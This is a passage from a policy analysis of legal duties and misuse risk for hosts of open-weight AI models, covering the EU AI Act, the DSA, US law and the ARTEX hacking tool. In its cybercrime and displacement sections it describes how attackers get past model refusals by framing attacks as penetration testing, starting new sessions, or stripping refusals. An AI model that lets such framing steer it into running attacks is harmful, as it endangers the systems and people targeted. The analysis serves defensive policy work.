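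A person who uses Ollama at home for private purposes is not a deployer, but an employer that runs it for staff is one, and must take steps to help them understand AI. The employer's other duties depend mostly on whether it uses the model for something high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Using a local copy instead of a hosted one doesn't change these duties.

### The December 2026 ban

The AI Act's most direct requirement for safeguards on systems that run open image models is a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban, added by a European Union amendment, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not offer a system meant to generate such material. It also may not offer one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material without "significant technical modification",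 unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The legislators' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. For a company that controls its system through a website, they could also include following up on misuse and reporting it. The law therefore now requires a host that runs an image editor under its own name to have some other protection, such as a filter, if the model doesn't reliably refuse.

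Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report, but only through measures that are reasonable for the system and how they released it. The legislators mention open-source releases here, which probably protects a developer that can't update copies on other people's machines. The developer would still be expected to fix its own upload.

Whether a developer must anticipate a change to its model may depend on what counts as a significant technical modification. A user can add a likeness model to an image generator by downloading one small file, and can remove a language model's refusals with one command. Both change how the model works but require little skill. The developer of an easily modified system may have to anticipate such changes if regulators consider the effort involved, but may not if they consider whether the software is still the developer's original.

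The ban applies to systems, so it may cover a Space that runs a model but not a file of the same model's weights on a hub. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation of Hugging Face, found that 73% of monitored requests were sexual and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Given these findings, the maker of a similar image editor would struggle to argue that such use was unforeseeable.

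A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the forbidden purpose. The ban doesn't apply to someone who makes these images privately at home, because that person isn't a deployer. Criminal law may still apply, and the person depicted can use any remedies national law offers to protect privacy, dignity and the right to one's own image.

### Hosting under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by a user, at the user's request. A service that also makes the information public for the user is an online platform and has additional duties. The definition fits a hub much better than an inference host.

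| Information | Does the DSA treat it as hosted? |
|---|---|
| A model that a user uploads to a hub | Yes, and a public upload also makes the hub an online platform |
| A model that a user publishes in Ollama's library | Yes, for the same reason |
| A customer's own model, stored by an inference host | Probably yes, though not as an online platform if the model stays private |
| An answer generated through an API and then deleted | Probably not |
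| A generated image that a user posts in a public gallery | Probably yes, once the user has posted it |
| A model on the user's own computer | No |

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service isn't liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about, provided that it acts quickly once it finds out. EU countries can't require it to monitor everything it stores, so a regulator can't use the DSA to make Hugging Face test every upload. This limits how much the law can do when makers hide what their models are for.

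#### Notice and action

Every hosting service, however small, must let people report illegal content electronically. The process has four steps:

1. Someone sends a notice that gives the content's exact location and explains why it is illegal. The person normally gives a name and email address, but doesn't have to when reporting child sexual abuse material.
2. The service confirms that it has received the notice, and then makes a prompt, careful and objective decision.
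3. If the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the service now counts as knowing about the content. It has to remove or block it quickly or risk liability.
4. The service tells the person who complained what it decided. If it restricts the content, it also gives the uploader its reasons.

Online platforms must also offer an internal appeal and let users take disputes to a certified outside body. Hugging Face's policy commits the company to take part in that process in good faith, according to ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users*. Small companies are exempt from many of the extra duties for platforms. Ollama has 14 employees and may be exempt if its finances are also below the limit, but it would still have to accept notices about models in its library.

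#### Can a model file be illegal content?

The DSA defines illegal content broadly, as any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity such as selling a product. A model file is information, so it can count as illegal content, but only if some other law makes the file or a related activity illegal.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains that applying such laws to AI is difficult because an AI system can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. If a model reproduces someone's private data word for word, one can argue that the data is inside the model file. That argument doesn't work for malware that wasn't in the training data but that the model could write on request.

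National laws against possessing or supplying models for generating child abuse imagery would make the model file itself illegal. The AI Act's new ban could also support a report against a Space that digitally undresses people in images. If offering the system is illegal, the page that offers it is arguably illegal content, and the hub would have to act on a clear notice. No EU law forbids a language model simply because it lacks refusals, so removal of most uncensored models still depends on the hub's own rules.

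The wording of a notice also matters. A moderator can easily recognise a page that advertises "undressing" women, but may have to run a vaguely described model to check a complaint that it produces illegal images. The hub could argue that such a complaint alone did not make the illegality clear.

#### Can a generated answer be illegal content?

An AI-generated image of child abuse is illegal content wherever a user posts it. On the more natural reading, the DSA's protection doesn't cover an inference host that generates such an image, so the host must defend itself under ordinary national law. The protection covers information provided by a user, but the user provided only the prompt, and the host's computers created the image. A host could argue that it had no say in the prompt or the weights, but that doesn't make the user the source of the image.

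Under the same reading, most of the DSA's duties don't apply to the host. If it stores nothing for users and publishes nothing, it doesn't need a notice system for the model's answers. An inference host with zero retention may therefore have fewer duties under the DSA than the hub that supplied its weights, even though only the host can see the prompts.

AI services can fall under the DSA in other ways. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission put ChatGPT on its list of services large enough for extra rules. These rules require very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content (White & Case, 2026). The designation doesn't settle whether an answer sent through an API is hosted information. Few inference hosts are likely to reach the threshold for the extra rules, which is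 45 million monthly users in the EU.

#### Enforcement so far

Regulators began looking at Hugging Face in July 2026, after AI Forensics published its findings. The French government's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the company to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). This is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission thinks the company broke the law.

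A case against X could show how strictly the Commission will enforce the DSA on generated images. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users got its chatbot, Grok, to produce at least 23,000 sexual images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that the DSA's existing rules should have helped prevent this, and asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or better enforcement of existing ones. The case against X is comparatively easy because related companies ran both the model and the website. With an open-weight model, the developer, the hub, the Space's creator and the company running the hardware may all be different, and each can argue that another was responsible.

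### Hosts and developers in US law

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for information someone else provides. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* contrasts this with the EU's approach, in which a host can lose its protection once it knows about illegal content. Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes and for some intellectual property and sex trafficking claims. Outside those exceptions, a hub has a strong argument that it isn't liable for a model a user uploaded, even after a complaint.

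An inference host has a weaker argument for immunity under Section 230, which does not protect a company for content that it helped to create, even in part. The host could argue that the user wrote the prompt, the developer trained the model and it only supplied the computing power. This is a better defence than OpenAI could offer for ChatGPT, since OpenAI both trained the model and runs it. But no person wrote the answer, so a court could decide that the host at least partly created it. A host that had removed the model's refusals or written a system message encouraging the harmful answer would have an even weaker defence.

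Most hosts fall outside state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A company that only serves another developer's model hasn't trained one, and light retraining wouldn't bring it near the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also targets large developers. Amazon or Microsoft could be covered by such laws for models they train themselves, but not simply for hosting gpt-oss or R1.

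### Voluntary guidance for hosts

Guidance from two American organisations deals more directly with hosting, though neither can enforce it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* in July 2024. It treats hosting services separately from developers, companies that adapt models and companies that build applications. It discusses measures including clear rules on use, consequences for breaking them and channels for reporting misuse. A hub can apply these to uploads, while an inference host can also apply them to prompts and customers.

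The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the first draft of its misuse guidance, AI 800-1, mainly for developers. The second draft, from January 2025, also covers other organisations in the supply chain and gives more advice on open models. It recommends that developers identify how someone might misuse a model, measure the risk and match the safeguards to it. An inference host is well placed to help with monitoring, because it can see misuse that the developer of an open-weight model can't.

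There is little public evidence that hosts have widely adopted these practices. AI Forensics found signs of moderation on only 3% of the Spaces it audited. The four commercial services compared earlier all have rules on use, and some may enforce them carefully, but the documents compared contain no enforcement figures. The EU's DSA requires many online platforms to report on their moderation, so outsiders may learn more about enforcement by hubs than by inference hosts.

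## Does easy hosting add misuse risk?

The voluntary guidance recommends monitoring by hosts, but this is worthwhile only if it prevents harm that would otherwise happen. Anyone determined enough can run the same model without a host. The added risk from easy hosting therefore depends on what offenders could do alone and how much the model helps them.

### The case that hosting adds little

The weights are public, so a government, a criminal group or a competent programmer can use them without a host. The largest models can run on rented GPUs, and smaller ones on a gaming computer. People with serious criminal plans also have reasons to avoid hosts, which may keep records, block prompts or close accounts. The offenders the Internet Watch Foundation observed on dark web forums had already decided to avoid cloud services.

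If most harm comes from such people, a host's safeguards mainly stop others who were unlikely to do much damage anyway. Ordinary customers bear much of the burden, because the safeguards flag harmless requests by mistake.

A stronger version of the argument also covers unskilled offenders, because one skilled person can run a model for many others. Running K3 on rented hardware costs about $2,014 a day, so a criminal with 1,000 customers could cover the rent by charging each about $2 a day. Strict rules at legitimate hosts would not shut down such a service and might drive customers to it. However, the service would have to advertise, and police could see the advertisements too.

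### What a host changes

The counterargument is that hosting also helps unskilled people, whose realistic alternative to hosted K3 is a much weaker model run at home. Opening an account is far quicker than setting up a rented machine. A host can also answer many requests at once, so one person can run several attacks in parallel.

Easy hosting also helps capable offenders to some extent. A skilled hacker who can self-host a model may still prefer not to, because getting a cluster to work could take two days that would otherwise go to hacking.

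The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a position between the two arguments. It accepts that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but considers highly motivated offenders a concern. The first point is a reason to worry less about hosts that serve a model with its refusals intact, but not about hosts that sell an uncensored model, because their customers don't have to remove the safeguards themselves.

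### How researchers measure marginal risk

Much of this debate goes back to 2024, when Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing the risk that open-weight models add to closed models and older technology:

1. Identify the threat, including who the offenders are, what resources they have and how they would act.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
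3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make them wrong.

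Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk of two harms. They judged it low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, because further training let non-experts make images of a particular person and defences were weak.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring and left open the possibility of restricting access later, partly because the evidence was poor. According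 to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency thought that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models could do.

More recent work questions whether one comparison at release is enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still jailbreak the model, and that further training can weaken its protections after release. It proposes predefined triggers for retesting a model. Casper and colleagues add that developers of closed models have reported that their models are approaching critical levels of risk, so open-weight models could soon reach those levels too.

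Kapoor and NTIA mainly examined what happens when a developer publishes weights, but the question of whether easy hosting adds misuse risk arises only after that.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, 100 capable people attempt a harmful act, and each has a 10% chance of success with or without a host. Easy hosting raises the number of unskilled people who also try from 50 to 1,000.

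| Success rate of unskilled people | Expected successes without hosts | Expected successes with hosts | Added by hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 + 0.05 = 10.05 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 19 |

In both rows, hosting adds the same 950 people:

added successes = (1,000 − 50) × success rate of unskilled people

The success rate depends largely on how much skill the model supplies. A model that only answers questions leaves the user to ask the right ones, notice mistakes and carry out the plan. Most unskilled people would still fail, so giving more of them access would do little damage. But if the model can plan and carry out the attack after the user names a target, lack of access may be the main thing stopping unskilled people. Hosting can therefore become more dangerous as models improve, even if the hosts change nothing. In this example, once the newcomers'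 success rate reaches about 1.05%, they add as many successes as all the capable people achieve.

The example also assumes that hosts don't help capable people. If hosting let each of them attack twice as many targets at the same success rate, they would succeed 20 times instead of 10, a far larger increase than the 0.95 in the first row.

Counting successes treats every success as equally bad, so the calculation needs one more term:

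expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If a capable person's success did 100 times as much damage as an unskilled person's, then at the 2% success rate hosting would raise total harm by less than 2%, from 1,001 to 1,020 units, even though successes would almost triple. Severity can also make a small number of added attempts matter. If hosting added only ten people who attempted a biological attack, each with a one in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths.

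The result also depends on whether the comparison removes one host or all of them. If one of twenty hosts closed, most of its customers would probably move to the others, so its marginal risk could be close to zero. The same could be true of each of the twenty, even if hosting as a whole accounted for 19 extra successes.

### Cybercrime: how much skill the model supplies

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools that supposedly did this, but it was unclear whether any used an open model. By late 2026, there was much stronger evidence that criminals were using open models this way.

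ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to break into computer systems, was released in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer said it was for authorised security testing. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands and run them. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI believes people with minimal technical expertise can use ARTEX for complex attacks on several targets at once.

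An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little the user may have to contribute. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described it at a conference (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attacker picked the target and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a website's database. This is much closer to the second row of the worked example than the first, although one success does not show how many similar attempts failed.

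#### What the British evidence supports

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Johnson, the NCSC attributed the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost to programs like ARTEX used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell illicit access to models run by others.

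Both sides of the debate can cite the NCSC's findings. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their agents used tools already available to ordinary attackers. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. The agency called this an uplift in capability. Its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals.

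This is good evidence for the argument about speed and scale, but weaker evidence for the FBI's bolder claim that complete beginners are succeeding. To fill in the worked example, researchers would need to know how often unskilled people fail, which is hard to measure because victims rarely report attacks they didn't notice.

Capable attackers use ARTEX too, so the total number of attacks doesn't show whether easy hosting adds misuse risk. Officials have connected it to breaches of CIA and FBI systems by hackers linked to China (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Microsoft said Chinese state-backed attackers used it against customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company. An early version of the FBI's alert described access to more than 2,250 of those customers' systems, but the later text in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only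 attempted sign-ins.

#### Hosted model or private copy?

ARTEX has no model of its own, so it connects to outside providers. It can use Claude and GPT, but the FBI reports that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the attacker-controlled installations that analysts examined. These models are capable and cheap, and they show no obvious guardrails when the user describes the task as penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses).

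A DeepSeek model can run on DeepSeek's own service, at another host or on an attacker's computer, and it is unknown how many of these attacks used each. Many probably used hosted access, given the connection to outside providers. However, a compressed copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash can run on an expensive laptop, so some of these attackers could probably do without a host if they accepted slower and less accurate answers.

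Amazon found that groups linked to China stole access keys for AI models on a large scale and used them to run more inference, which powered the search for further keys (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The groups were therefore using hosted models, though it is unclear whether these were open or closed. Because they weren't paying, the case doesn't show that they would have chosen a host at normal prices. But they were skilled enough to organise large-scale theft and still used other people's model services, which undermines the assumption that hosts are useless to capable offenders.

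#### Whether hosting caused the rise

Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. The NCSC reported a marked rise two months later. By then, hosts had been selling open-weight models for years, and DeepSeek had released its V4 generation by April. ARTEX was newer, so it probably contributed more to the increase than hosting did.

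Better models may also have contributed. In August, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported growing concern among researchers about cheaper, more efficient models. Hosting could still have been necessary for many of the attacks, because ARTEX is useless without a capable model to connect it to.

### Fraud: more attempts at a familiar crime

For fraud, the worked example should emphasise the number of attempts, because one offender can make thousands. If one phishing message in 10,000 works, a fraudster who sends 20,000 will get two victims on average. If a host makes it practical to write and personalise 200,000, the same fraudster will get twenty on average, even though the number of offenders and the success rate of each message haven't changed.

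A small model on an ordinary laptop can write a convincing phishing message, so a fraudster needs a host less than someone who wants a model to carry out a network attack. Writing the message may not be the main obstacle to phishing either. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters and operating systems already detect phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If filters block most of the additional messages a fraudster generates with a hosted model, the number of victims will grow more slowly than the number of messages.

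Amazon found a more sophisticated use of AI against cryptocurrency exchanges. Greig reports that attackers inserted deepfakes into live identity checks to get past them. It is unknown whether the attackers used a model through a host, a local copy or a closed model. The method matters for proposals for identity checks at hosts and GPU rental companies, because someone who can deceive an exchange this way might deceive a host too.

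ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. Criminals could use such data for fraud, possibly without further help from a model. In that case a host's phishing filter would not stop the fraud, but a filter that recognised the original intrusion might have prevented both the intrusion and the fraud.

### Biology: a small chance of severe harm

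The evidence on biological misuse comes from tests rather than from known offenders, so the route an attacker would choose is also unknown. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main barrier to an attack, and that stronger protections might be possible at later stages.

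Those studies concern much weaker models than today's and are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's later experiments with gpt-oss suggested a slight increase over other open models. The tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards leave little doubt that a determined user can get an open model to answer, but it is still uncertain how much the answers help a novice with practical laboratory work.

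Dividing offenders into capable and unskilled also works poorly in biology, where someone may have one of the skills they need and lack another. Hosting could give a trained biologist who knows nothing about GPUs a large model that they couldn't have set up alone. A computer specialist with no laboratory experience could run the model without a host, but would need the model to supply the laboratory skill, which is probably harder.

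Hosting's low price and high speed matter less here than in cybercrime, because one person planning an attack would ask far fewer questions than a network of hacking agents. The main attraction would be easy access to a larger model. Someone planning mass murder also has an unusually strong reason to avoid a company that might keep records. For these reasons, hosting could add very few attempts, but even a few can matter when the harm is severe, as the calculation with ten attackers showed.

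### Where blocked users go

A host that blocks an offender prevents harm only if the offender gives up or finds something worse.

| Blocked user's next step | Obstacle that remains | Evidence the offender may leave |
|---|---|---|
| New session at the same host | Almost none | The same account and payment details |
| New account at the same host | A new email address and perhaps a new card | Details that the host may be able to link to the old account |
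| Less strict host | Finding one and paying it | Account and billing records, perhaps without prompts |
| Stolen key or illegal reseller | Finding a seller or stealing a key | Activity under someone else's account, which the owner may notice on the bill |
| Rented GPUs | Skill, and a higher price for large models | A payment and a rental history |
| Home computer | A suitable computer and a weaker model | Files on the machine, if the police seize it |

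The problem in the first row is common. Loui told the conference that when a model refuses a request, attackers can start a new session and try again, and that this worked well enough for many of them. Blocking single requests is therefore weak protection unless the host notices repeated attempts and acts against the account.

Attackers using ARTEX chose DeepSeek even though the tool also supports Claude and GPT, which suggests that some attackers already choose less strict models over stricter ones. The FBI lists missing guardrails among the reasons for DeepSeek's popularity, but it also lists low cost, so these attackers might have chosen DeepSeek even if all the models had been equally strict.

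ARTEX was hard to withdraw. Its developer took down the original copy on GitHub on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse, but other people's copies and a paid version remained available. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Removal can reduce access even when determined users find copies, as it probably did with Civitai's celebrity models.

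Displacement can go into the calculation as a share of the people whom hosts block:

successes prevented = people blocked × share who find no substitute × success rate

Suppose hosts block 600 of the 950 unskilled people whom hosting added, and half of those blocked find an equally good substitute. At a 2% success rate, the safeguards prevent 600 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 6 successes. At a 0.1% rate, they prevent 0.3. If the substitute is instead a weaker model run at home, the safeguards also prevent some of the harm that those who switch to it would have done.

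Strict rules at hosts therefore work best when a blocked customer's next option is much worse, as it is for an unskilled person who wants K3. They work poorly against someone who wants phishing messages that a model on a laptop can write. They also work better if many hosts have similar rules, since a blocked customer then has fewer places to go. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues more broadly that no single organisation can solve the misuse of open-weight models.

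### What host records are worth

The formula leaves out the evidence lost when offenders are driven away from hosts. Hosted use can leave records of an account, a payment and sometimes the prompts, whereas a private copy usually leaves nothing outside the user's own computer. If a strict host pushes a careless fraudster to a local model, the fraudster may do less damage but be harder to catch.

Records can also expose an operation that no filter stopped. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Pirater pour survivre*, describes how malicious agents revealed their attacks to Amazon without their operators intending it. Amazon sells access to models, so this is a case of a hosting company detecting offenders. It is weaker evidence that monitoring customers works, because Greig attributes the findings to a threat investigation and does not mention Amazon banning any customer from its model service.

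A host's account records may not identify an offender who uses a stolen key, because they would name the customer it was stolen from. However, that customer may notice an unexpected bill and discover the theft before anyone detects an attack.

Hosts that delete prompts lose much of this value, though their billing details and request times may still help police connect an account to a known crime.

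A host that detects an offender therefore has to choose whether to close the account at once or first preserve the records and contact the police. Closing it immediately stops the offender's access there but may cut off further evidence. Waiting could lead to an arrest but leaves the offender with a working model in the meantime. Waiting would be hard to defend during an attack on a hospital, but an immediate ban may achieve very little against a group that steals keys and can replace a closed account within minutes.

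Kapoor and colleagues suggested that developers could work with hosts on monitoring, because a host knows which models it runs. For example, a developer could warn hosts about a new jailbreak, and hosts could describe attacks that the developer could not see. Sharing the names of banned customers would do more to stop them from moving to another host, but one host's mistake could then shut an innocent person out of many services.

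### What restrictions would cost

Not all the benefits of open-weight models depend on hosts, but many people can only afford to use the models through one. Kapoor and colleagues list wider innovation, scientific research, outside scrutiny of models, more competition, and giving more people a say in what a model may do. They mention a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and therefore needed a model without safety filters. If hosts refused to run such a model, a well-funded laboratory could run it itself, but a student might have to abandon the project.

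Restrictions would probably hurt security work the most. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that a request to find a software flaw is not necessarily misuse, which makes it difficult to separate attackers from defenders. ARTEX's users exploit this ambiguity when they describe an attack as penetration testing. A host that refused all such requests would also turn away the people who find and fix flaws. Exempting verified security teams would do less damage to legitimate work, although an attacker could get past the check with a stolen account.

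A narrow filter on the most dangerous biology requests would affect fewer customers than a filter on hacking requests, and the possible harm from a biological attack justifies more false alarms for each attack prevented. For phishing, limiting volume and acting against accounts that behave like spam operations seems more promising than judging each message, since a fraudulent email can look much like an honest one.

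Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not specify how to weigh these benefits against the risks, but the worked example can show the size of the trade-off. Suppose the hosts have a million legitimate customers and their safeguards wrongly block 1% of them, or 10,000 people. At a 2% success rate, the safeguards prevent six harmful acts, so about 1,700 customers are blocked for each act prevented. At a 0.1% success rate, the ratio is about 33,000 to one. Most people would probably accept blocking 1,700 customers to keep a hospital's computers running, but few would accept blocking 33,000 to stop one successful phishing email.
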